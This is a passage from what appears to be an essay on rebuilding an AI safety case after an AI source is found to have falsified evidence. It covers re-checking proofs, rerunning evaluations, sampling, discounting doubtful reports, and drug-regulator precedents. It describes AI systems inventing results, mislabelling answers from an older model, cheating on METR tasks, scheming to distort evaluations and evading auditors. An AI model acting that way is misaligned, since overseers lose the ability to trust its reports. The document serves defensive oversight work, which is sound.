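2. List the axioms that the proof uses. Lean has three standard ones, and anything else points to a gap or an added assumption.
3. Run lean4checker, which passes the stored proofs through the kernel again. This can expose code that added a theorem without having it checked.
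4. Run comparator. People write the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, and the tool builds the suspect proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves that exact statement.

A proof by a discredited AI should go straight to the fourth check, because just building a malicious Lean project can compromise the computer and make any later check on it unreliable. Even comparator relies on Lean's logic and kernel, on the sandbox, and on people having written the statement correctly. It can't check proofs that leave part of the calculation to compiled code, so someone would have to prove those parts another way.

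People are most needed to check the statement being proved. After an AI system called Gauss produced a large proof about prime numbers, Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked how anyone knows that the statement is correct and that the AI's definitions mean what they seem to mean. Morrison (2025) suggests putting the statement in a separate file with no special notation and as few definitions as possible. This would be harder for a sandbox than in pure mathematics, where a shared library already defines most of the terms. If the AI defined "outgoing traffic" to cover only one network protocol, the proof could be valid even though the sandbox leaked through another.

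**Computations.** A clean environment is a machine the source never had access to, with software from its original publisher and inputs from a copy the source could not edit. Rerunning the code there will show whether it produced the reported number. It won't show whether the code calculates the right thing, since a faulty script gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone also has to read the code or write a short independent version of the main calculation. If the computation involves randomness, the team should decide before seeing the new result how large a difference it will tolerate.

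**Measurements.** FDA allowed Cetero's customers to reanalyse old samples only if data showed that the samples had not degraded in storage. Otherwise they had to repeat the study. Similarly, an AI developer should establish that an evaluation's transcripts are complete and unaltered before anyone marks them again. If the discredited AI could have edited them, the developer should run the evaluation again.

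The labels need checking as well as the contents. Raptim's skin samples were real, but it attributed them to the wrong donor. Similarly, an AI could file genuine answers from an older, weaker model under the name of the new one. People could grade every answer correctly and still learn nothing about the new model. They would discover the error only by comparing the file with the server's record of which model had run.

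Reviewers who see only the finished report are at a serious disadvantage. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), AI reviewers that read only a paper's text could not tell if all its ablation studies were made up. (An ablation study removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes.) In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors looked for four kinds of fault in AI-written research and were significantly more accurate with the logs and code than with the paper alone. The logs showed, for instance, whether the reported findings had been selected from a larger set of results.

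**Judgements and summaries.** There is usually nothing to rerun, and reading the source's summary first is likely to influence the new reviewer. The reviewer should start from the original transcripts and see the old conclusion only after writing their own. Some judgements are easy to verify even though nobody can define the criteria exactly, such as whether a picture contains a bus, an example from Bowkis and colleagues. It makes sense to spend less time on these and more on conclusions about what a result implies, where people's own judgement is also poor.

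**Searches that found nothing.** Reviewers can easily check a reported vulnerability by trying it, but a search that found none gives them nothing to try. They can see from the logs where the source looked, but not what it missed. Even an honest search can be too shallow to support its conclusion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They asked an AI agent to design a way to detect when a model's data no longer resembled its training data. Within 14 hours, the agent had rejected all six approaches it considered. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one of the human experts called "a huge leap".

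Planting known problems roughly measures how well the new search works. If the searchers find a fraction d of the problems that exist, and never report a problem that isn't there, a report of "nothing found" has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − d) in favor of there being no problem. A search that finds 8 of 10 planted problems has a ratio of 5, so an empty result is fairly good evidence. If it finds only 1 in 10, the ratio is about 1.1 and an empty result is almost no evidence. Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of d too high.

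### Why dropping tainted results is not neutral

Leaving out the bad data and recalculating sounds like the cautious choice, but it can change the result a great deal. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to those attempts:

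| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts multiplied the standard estimate by more than six. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Dropping a result assumes that it would have resembled the results that remain. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do honestly, for example, that assumption would be wrong and the estimate would be too high.

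METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, though the benchmark scores came from OpenAI.

The same thing can happen on a small scale in the running example. Suppose someone has deleted the 22 answers that grader G never opened. People mark the other 78 again and confirm 75 failures and 3 correct answers. The model's success rate could be any of the following:

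- 3 out of 100, or 3%, if all the missing answers were failures.
- 3 out of 78, or 3.8%, if the developer drops them.
- 25 out of 100, or 25%, if they were all correct.

If the red line is 10%, claim A looks safe when the developer drops the missing answers, but it fails under the worst-case assumption about them. The grader's reason for skipping them therefore matters. If it skipped the longest answers, and these were the most likely to contain a complete protocol, the 3.8% figure would be much too low.

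The developer should calculate the result under each way of treating the missing questions and publish all the results. A claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability must hold under the treatment that makes the model look most capable. If it doesn't, the developer should regard the claim as unsupported and rerun those questions.

### How well reviewers judge AI research

Item-by-item review is only useful if reviewers can tell good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their data and experiments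 were poorly chosen and their conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the AI reviewers were too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and they mixed the most damaging faults with many minor ones. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

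Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that the AI reviewers are accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A developer testing a reviewer for revalidation should give it both work known to be sound and work known to be faulty.

The researchers found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft. Checking results against the underlying work may therefore catch many careless errors, but five cases are very few, and there was no sign that anyone had tried to hide the errors.

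Human reviewers are not very consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors in the Kirgis study had spent months on the same questions, so they were better prepared than most reviewers. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

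Reviewers do worse when someone has deliberately planted faults. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors missed planted faults on 114 of 155 occasions (74%) and fully identified them on only 17%. A review that finds nothing wrong should therefore count for less if the source is proven to have falsified evidence than if it only made honest mistakes.

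### What a random sample can rule out

A developer with hundreds of suspect items will want to check a random sample and accept the rest if the sample is clean. Suppose a fraction p of the items are bad and people check n of them. If the collection is large and the checkers recognise every bad item they see, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n checks find no faults, the highest fault rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 60 checks, this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation, in this case 5%.

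That may be good enough for training data, where a few bad labels in a hundred might do little harm, but it is much less reassuring for a safety case, where one false report can decide whether a model is released. If exactly one of 200 reports is bad, a random sample of 60 has only a 30% chance of including it. To reach 95%, people would have to check 190 of the 200, so they might as well check them all.

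The figures are worse if checkers miss bad items. If they recognise only one in four, a fault rate of nearly 20% is still plausible after 60 clean checks, and the chance of catching the single bad report falls from 30% to 7.5%.

The first items to check should therefore be the ones the argument depends on most, which can be identified from the support sets found in the tracing stage. An item that belongs to every support set of the top claim comes first, because the claim is unsupported without it. In the running example, this is the cyber evaluation, which was the only evidence for claim B. The comparison of the two model versions looks minor but is also urgent, because the red-team report can't be used until someone has answered the reviewer's objection.

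Giving these items priority only slightly reduces the chance of catching a bad report among the rest. Suppose the argument depends mostly on 10 of the 200 reports, and the developer can check 60. If people check all 10 and choose the other 50 at random, they are certain to examine a bad report among the 10, compared with a 30% chance if they chose all 60 at random. For a bad report among the remaining 190, the chance falls only from 30% to 26%. A source that falsified results to get a model approved would have had the most to gain from falsifying the important ones, so there is no reason to assume that the faults are spread evenly.

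The random checks are still worth doing because they may reveal a kind of fault nobody had thought of. If they do, the developer can no longer accept the unchecked items of the same type based on the sample, and people should either examine all of those items or redo the work.

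## Weighing the support that remains

After the re-checks, some evidence has been restored to the safety case and some has been permanently excluded. Much of the rest is still in doubt, such as reports that passed a check that might have missed a fault, or reports from a source that people suspect but have not caught falsifying anything. Even a claim with a support set free of the discredited source can rest on weak evidence, so the developer also has to judge how strong the remaining support is.

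### What a report from a doubtful source is worth

The likelihood ratio in Good's measure can reflect doubts about the source. The calculation below is original and uses invented numbers, so it illustrates the reasoning and is not an established method.

Suppose an honest source reports in favour of a claim with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. Let q be the chance that the source is compromised and reports favourably whatever the facts. If the claim is true, a favourable report can come about in two ways. Either the source is compromised, with probability q, or it is honest and finds in favour, with probability (1 − q)a. The same reasoning applies if the claim is false, with b in place of a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

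((1 − q)a + q) / ((1 − q)b + q)

With the pass rates used earlier, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, a report from a fully trusted source has a ratio of 19. A 10% chance of compromise lowers it to 6.6, and a 50% chance lowers it to 1.9. Once investigators have proved falsification, q is 1 and the ratio falls to 1.

If compromise affects everything the source produces, the ratio for n favourable reports on the same claim is

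((1 − q)aⁿ + q) / ((1 − q)bⁿ + q)

The numerator is a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and the denominator can't be less than q. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q, however many reports there are.

| Favourable reports | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 361 | 72 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | about 6 trillion | 60 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | about 10⁶⁴ | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
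| Upper limit (1/q) | none | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If the ten reports were independent, their combined weight would be 19 to the tenth power, or about 6 trillion. With a 10% chance that their source is compromised, they are worth 6.4, slightly less than one report alone. This happens because an honest source makes mistakes. Even if the claim is true, an honest source would report favourably ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, whereas a compromised source always would. A longer unbroken run of favourable reports is therefore stronger evidence that the source is compromised.

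In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes it very difficult to reach high confidence. According to their calculations, some analyses of the prime number tests used in cryptography underestimate the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

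The formula assumes that honest reports err independently of one another, which is often untrue of AI systems because they share training and blind spots. It also assumes that a compromised source never reports unfavourably. One unfavourable report among ten would therefore prove the source honest and raise the ratio to 19⁸, or about 17 billion. In practice, a mixed record does not prove honesty, because a source that falsified results on purpose could include an occasional bad one.

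Another assumption is that compromise is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. That may be wrong if, for example, a grader is related to the model it marks and would cover for it only if the model were dangerous. Suppose the chance of compromise is 10% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. One favourable report then has a ratio of 2.9. The upper limit is 1 divided by the chance of compromise if the claim is false, which is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After 30 consecutive favourable reports, the ratio for the whole run drops just below 1, so the run counts slightly against the claim.

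Nobody can measure q for a source that is only under suspicion, but a developer can calculate how low q must be for the evidence to be as strong as the decision requires. For a single report to favour the claim by 10 to 1, q must be below about 4.8%. If the decision needs 100 to 1, no number of reports from that source will be enough unless q is below 1%. In that case, the developer has to defend the statement that there is less than a 1% chance the source was compromised, and reviewers can say whether they believe it.

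A second source helps far more than further reports from the first. With q at 10%, a second favourable report from the same source raises the ratio from 6.6 to 8.9, while one from a separate source with the same q raises it to 43. The figure of 43 assumes that one source being compromised doesn't make the other more likely to be. If there is a 5% chance that a single fault, such as a bug in a shared script, corrupts both, the ratio can't exceed 20.

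In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should restore the original confidence or increase it. On this calculation, the answer depends on what the developer believed beforehand. If the developer had allowed for a 5% chance of compromise and an investigation reduces it to 1%, the ratio for one report rises from 9.8 to 16. If the developer had never considered compromise, the remaining 1% chance lowers the ratio from 19 to 16.

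### How confidence in subclaims combines

A likelihood ratio covers one claim and its evidence. To judge the top claim, the developer also has to combine the claims beneath it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, December 2025) presents a method for this. It defines confidence in a claim as the assessors' own estimate of the probability that it is true, and doubt as 1 minus confidence.

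Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. One multiplies the confidence in the subclaims, which is right if they are independent and all necessary. The other adds up the doubts about them, which gives a lower bound on confidence in the claim however the subclaims are correlated. Both results shrink as the argument gains levels, and neither depends much on how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore no longer recommend these calculations for general use, and instead choose a formula according to how the subclaims relate to one another.

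The table applies the formulas to three subclaims with confidence c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.8. Each d is the corresponding doubt.

| Relation between subclaims | Confidence in the parent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any (sum of doubts) | at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |
| Independent and all necessary (product) | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Diverse | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |
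| Partitioned, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2c₃ | 0.865 |
| Contained | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.9 |
| Cumulative | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂), here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |

The same three numbers give results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the formula, so the choice of formula can matter more than the numbers. Whichever formula they use, the assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim.

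**Diverse** subclaims support the same parent by different means. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing and static analysis both indicate that a program contains no unreachable code. Each method rules out some of the ways the parent could be false, so doubt remains only where both miss something. If the methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is the doubt left by one multiplied by the doubt left by the other. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, that is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

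The side claim in this example is that the two methods are diverse and independent. If the assessors are only 90% confident of that, the calculation gives an overall confidence of about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because multiplying by the confidence in the side claim gives the argument no credit if that claim is false. If the methods merely shared some weaknesses, testing would still give 95% confidence, and allowing for that would bring the total to about 99%. The lower figure is safer after a discovery like the one about grader G, because if G turned out to have produced both results, neither would support the confidence originally placed in it.

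When subclaims are **contained**, one removes every concern that the others remove, so the others add nothing and the parent claim gets the highest individual confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for building arguments this way on purpose, but they recommend this formula as a conservative limit when nobody can justify independence.

A discovery can move two reports from the diverse row to the contained row. Suppose the developer has 90% confidence in claim A from one report and 80% from another. If the reports are independent, the combined confidence is 98%. If the developer then learns that both teams used the same list of dangerous protocols, the conservative figure is 90%. Doubt has risen from 2% to 10%, although neither report has become less credible on its own.

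Independence matters most when each report is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two subclaims with 49% confidence each. The formula for diverse subclaims gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% if the subclaims overlap completely to 98% if they don't overlap at all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the result under each possibility and investigating further if the difference is important.

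**Partitioned** subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as a different hazard. Assessors average their confidence in the parts, weighting each by its share of the risk. In one example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts gives 90.5% overall. Multiplying by 99% for the side claim that the parts are separate and complete lowers this to 89.6%. If a discredited AI drew up the list of hazards, the 99% is the first figure to question.

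**Cumulative** subclaims depend on one another in sequence, as when staff must detect an attack before they can respond to it. Each subclaim's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and the product of these probabilities is the confidence in the parent claim.

These calculations come late in the process. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) had already divided confidence into four parts: logical soundness, probability, the search for defeaters, and residual risks. In the new method, assessors estimate probabilities only after they have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters, so they can't calculate a figure for claim A while a doubt under it is unresolved. A high score for one of two diverse reports can't establish the claim either, because the status rules still require both subclaims to be true.

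### When a high percentage hides weak evidence

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a graph in which each node is an uncertain fact and the arrows show which facts affect which others. In their software testing example, an "oracle" decides whether each test result counts as a pass, the same job grader G does. The oracle may be wrong, particularly if the specification it works from is wrong.

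With the probabilities Bloomfield and Rushby assume, a correct program passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3, which they attribute partly to the poor oracle. The network still gives 99.49% confidence that a program that passes is correct, mostly because their assumptions already make the program about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

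A developer who has lost some evidence can underestimate the loss by asking assessors only how confident they are now. Their confidence may drop only from 99.5% to 98.5%, but this means their doubt has tripled, from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the confidence that remains rests mostly on prior belief. It helps to ask for the likelihood ratio as well, and to find out where the prior belief came from, since the discredited AI may have contributed to that too.

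Bloomfield and Rushby then require evidence that testers can readily check the specification, which makes a good oracle more likely. An incorrect program now passes only 13.33% of the time, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. Better evidence about whoever marks the tests thus more than doubles the evidential value of a pass, with no extra tests. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the numbers, and they value the network mainly for showing which relationships matter.

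They also give a formula for how doubt about an argument affects the total risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. In the safety case outlined at the start, the limit is a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing a disaster. Suppose the developer is 99% confident in the argument but thinks the probability would be 10⁻³ if it were wrong. The total is then about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. When the permitted risk is this small, even a slight loss of confidence in the argument matters a great deal. The 10⁻³ is invented, but any figure well above the limit leads to a similar conclusion.

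### Discounting in subjective logic

A single probability can't distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one with no evidence at all. Subjective logic keeps them apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate an opinion from r observations in favour and s against:

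- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and is usually 2. Herd and Heinemann apply the method to a car's system for detecting traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief of about 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data.

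Trust discounting does something similar for a doubtful source. In its simplest form, it multiplies belief and disbelief by a trust factor t between 0 and 1 and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann mention the technique but do not apply it.

Grader G reported that the model failed 97 of 100 questions. The table shows the opinion that the model fails a question of this kind, at three levels of trust in G.

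| Trust in G | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.015 | 0.510 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Distrusting G never increases disbelief, which is appropriate because a claim can lose its support without being false. For counter-evidence, such as the car missing too many cones on the road, Herd and Heinemann use another operation, the refuting challenger. This operation moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. It would suit claim A if people marked the answers again and found that the model had given working protocols.

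Turning an opinion into a single probability can hide how much support has been lost. The usual method adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. This share, called the base rate, is often 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim. At half trust, the opinion about G's result becomes 0.73, which looks like moderate support even though more than half of the opinion is uncertainty. At zero trust it becomes 0.5, which comes entirely from the base rate. Anyone presenting the result to a release board should therefore show the belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately.

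The order of discounting and combining also matters. Subjective logic combines independent opinions through an operation called cumulative fusion, which in effect adds up their evidence. Suppose G had produced ten such reports. If the developer discounts each by half and then combines them as independent, belief rises to 0.88 and uncertainty falls to 0.09, so repetition restores most of the trust that the discount removed. If the developer combines the reports first and discounts the total once, belief is 0.48 and uncertainty is 0.50. Combining first is the right order when a single fault could affect all ten reports.

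Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because methods like it try to assess an argument's logic, its strength and the objections to it all at once, while Assurance 2.0 deals with each separately. That is a good reason not to use subjective logic for the final decision. During an investigation, though, much of the argument isn't sound yet, and it seems useful to record how much is unknown.

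### The dispute over numbers

Some engineers think nobody should quantify confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) say in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, that they know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. They object that proponents rarely test these techniques with controlled experiments or historical studies, and usually just present an example in which the answer looks plausible.

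Graydon and Holloway also altered the published examples until the answers became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples and reply to them:

- An argument has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Most methods still give the parent a high score. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that theirs would too, but say that the weak subclaim would have failed the logical assessment, so nobody would have got as far as calculating.
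- Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.
- In a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the side claim, so their figure would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%.

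The third reply is convincing. The first depends on people noticing the weak subclaim during the logical assessment, and after a discovery they may be under pressure to let it through. With equal weights, 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 60% average over 93%, so no one would notice the problem from the score. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the older calculations as a supplement because a weak subclaim lowers their results more. The second reply relies on assessors lowering their estimates when someone splits a subclaim, which the formula doesn't require.

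None of the replies answers the original complaint about testing. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids known absurdities, but their evidence also consists of worked examples. They have not shown that high-scoring arguments go wrong less often than low-scoring ones. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion.

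Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. To show the danger of relying on numbers, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. A reasonable compromise is to use numbers to compare arguments and find weak points, but not as a pass mark for release. A calculation can show that ten reports from a suspect source add almost no support, even if nobody can say whether confidence in the top claim is 90% or 97%.

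### Scoring a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried the older calculations on part of a safety case for frontier AI. The case, based on the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, was that a model posed no unacceptable risk of helping with cyber-attacks. They scored the claim that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day.

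Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for illustration, such as 0.6 that the evidence on monitoring establishes its claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded to 0. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 0.2. They calculated that reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% for each of the seven components, counting the side claims. A complete safety case has many more components, and 95% may be too low where the harm is catastrophic.

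Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their new method to the same example. They concluded that the subclaims are cumulative, because staff can't update the safety case in response to an attack that nobody has detected. The right formula is therefore still the product of the confidence in the three subclaims (48%, 81% and 56%), which is about 22%. The choice of formula doesn't explain the low score. With those inputs, the argument is weak, and the developer would have to improve the monitoring or find another argument.

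Barrett and colleagues did obtain estimates for the defeaters, using a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini in 40 expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The instances gave probabilities over up to five rounds, seeing a summary of the previous round each time, and stopped early if their answers were close enough. The final figure gave more weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

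The panel estimated a 62% to 73% chance that each of seven defeaters was right. It gave the highest figure to the concern that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation. It gave only 19% to the eighth defeater, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the results varied little, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

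This stability shows only that the same model keeps giving similar answers, though Barrett and colleagues present it as a strength. Fifty instances of one model are one source by the reasoning above, and the upper limit of 1/q applies to the whole panel. Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions that had already been settled, and found it better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. That is some evidence that the panel can forecast public events, but much weaker evidence that a language model can judge how likely other language models are to scheme.

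These estimates provide one of the factors that Barrett and colleagues use to rank defeaters. They would start with the defeaters that are most likely and quickest to settle, so that a real flaw is found early. Scheming would come last by likelihood alone, but its potential damage to the rest of the argument could move it up, since a scheming model could distort many evaluations at once.

Their ranking assumes that the defeaters are independent, which is rarely true when many of them concern the same AI. In the running example, there might be separate doubts about G's marks, its comparison of the two model versions and its summaries of transcripts. Each might look minor and slow to resolve. But if the access logs showed whether G had opened the files it reported on, one search of them could settle part of each doubt, so the developer should run that search before working through the list.

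## Deciding what may continue and rebuilding the argument

The model is probably still in use while people search logs and regrade answers. Before they finish, someone has to decide whether it may stay in use, and people then have to repair the safety case. No AI developer or regulator appears to have published rules for doing this after an AI source is discredited. Drug regulators have rules for a similar problem, because they have several times lost confidence in a laboratory whose studies supported many approvals.

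### Medicines that lost their evidence

In 2023, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the medicines that Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, India, had tested for companies in the EU. Synapse ran bioequivalence studies, which check that a generic medicine delivers as much of its active substance to the body as the original does. A successful study lets the generic's maker rely on the original's clinical trials. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) explains that without one, the generic might deliver too much of the drug and cause side effects, or too little and fail to work.

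Spanish inspectors had found over 20 studies in which pairs of subjects had overlapping blood-level curves, a sign that someone may have copied them. Synapse could not rule out deliberate misrepresentation. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023), around 35 of the more than 400 medicines had enough supporting data to keep their standing. EMA recommended suspending the others until their makers supplied new data, and refusing pending applications that relied solely on Synapse's data. EMA's *Synapse* records that a re-examination allowed one more medicine to keep its standing, and that the European Commission made the outcome binding in May 2024.

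EMA had already dealt with three similar cases. At GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, inspectors found manipulated electrocardiograms. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015), a January notice, covers over 1,000 products, and a second notice with the same title, from May, gives the final figures. At Panexcell in Mumbai, samples from different patients were suspiciously alike, according to EMA's *Panexcell*. EMA's *Synchron Research Service* and *Synchron* describe the first and final decisions on a laboratory in Ahmedabad.

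| Laboratory | EMA's final opinion | Kept on other data | Recommended for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences | May 2015 | around 300 forms and strengths | around 700 forms and strengths |
| Panexcell | July 2020 | none | all |
| Synchron | September 2022 | around 20 medicines, then 8 more | around 100 medicines |
| Synapse | March 2024 | around 35 medicines, then 1 more | the rest of over 400 |

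The GVK figures count every form and strength separately, so they are larger than a count of medicines would be. In all four cases, what happened to a product depended mainly on whether other evidence was available. Panexcell's customers lost all their affected products because none had adequate data from another source.

The Synapse decisions show how regulators work out whether the remaining evidence is enough:

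- Two companies' metformin survived because another laboratory had tested the highest and lowest strengths. EMA's guideline allows those results to cover the strength in between, which was the one Synapse had tested.
- Sunitinib survived because EMA's guidance requires only a study in fasting subjects, and another laboratory had done it. Synapse had run the unnecessary study, in subjects who had eaten.
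- Fesoterodine and ursodeoxycholic acid survived because Synapse had run only pilot studies, and other laboratories had run the main ones.
- Prolonged-release nevirapine did not survive. It needs three kinds of study, and Synapse had run the one most likely to reveal a difference from the original.

In terms of support sets, nevirapine needed all three items and had lost one. EMA could settle these questions fairly because its guidelines already stated which studies each product needed. An AI developer whose safety case never specified the evidence it needed will have to decide that after the AI is discredited, when the answer determines whether a product stays on sale.

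### Who has to prove what

EMA invited the companies to supply evidence that their medicines were equivalent to the originals. It did not have to show that any of the medicines were bad. Many companies defended the Synapse studies instead, and EMA rejected their arguments:

- Several regulators had inspected Synapse before and found nothing wrong. EMA replied that inspections can miss serious violations.
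- Companies had reanalysed the data, some with software for spotting duplicated curves, and found problems in only two studies. EMA replied that Synapse's quality system had failed to prevent or detect the known faults, so others could exist that were hard or impossible to find.
- Synapse had done only the clinical part of some studies, or only the laboratory part. EMA rejected them anyway, because it had found critical faults in both parts.
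- Nobody had reported unusual side effects or treatment failures. EMA replied that routine safety monitoring may not be able to detect such a problem and can't replace a bioequivalence study.

AI developers could easily make the same arguments. Their version of the fourth would be "The model has been on sale for six months without an incident." This is weak evidence that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon, since very few customers would have tried.

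The companies' other evidence also had to be complete and relevant. EMA didn't accept summaries of pilot studies, promises of new studies, or well-conducted studies that compared the generic with a product from outside the EU. An AI developer would make the last of these mistakes if it replaced a discredited evaluation with a good evaluation of a different model version.

This policy is strict, and it probably led EMA to suspend some good medicines, since EMA said in each of the four reviews that there was no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness. EMA could accept this because patients could usually take something else.

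As an exception, national authorities may postpone the suspension of a Synapse medicine for up to two years if it is critically important in their country, but the company must supply new data within one year. The exception rests on a judgement that patients would be worse off without the medicine, and it doesn't restore any evidence.

### FDA's validity assessment

FDA has a general policy for applications that contain unreliable data. It adopted the policy after investigators found that eleven generic drug companies had falsified data and four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) contains the policy and FDA's replies to critics. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* gives the 1998 procedures for staff.

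FDA normally applies the policy when a pattern of wrongful acts raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. It then stops its scientific review of the affected applications and begins a validity assessment. During the assessment, it determines how far the misconduct extends, inspects the company and reviews the company's own audit. FDA resumes the scientific review once it is satisfied that the data are reliable. Checking reliability first prevents reviewers from spending months interpreting results that turn out to be invented.

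The policy doesn't require proof of intent. FDA counts a pattern of errors caused by incompetence or negligence as a wrongful act, so a pattern of unintentional errors by an AI would also count.

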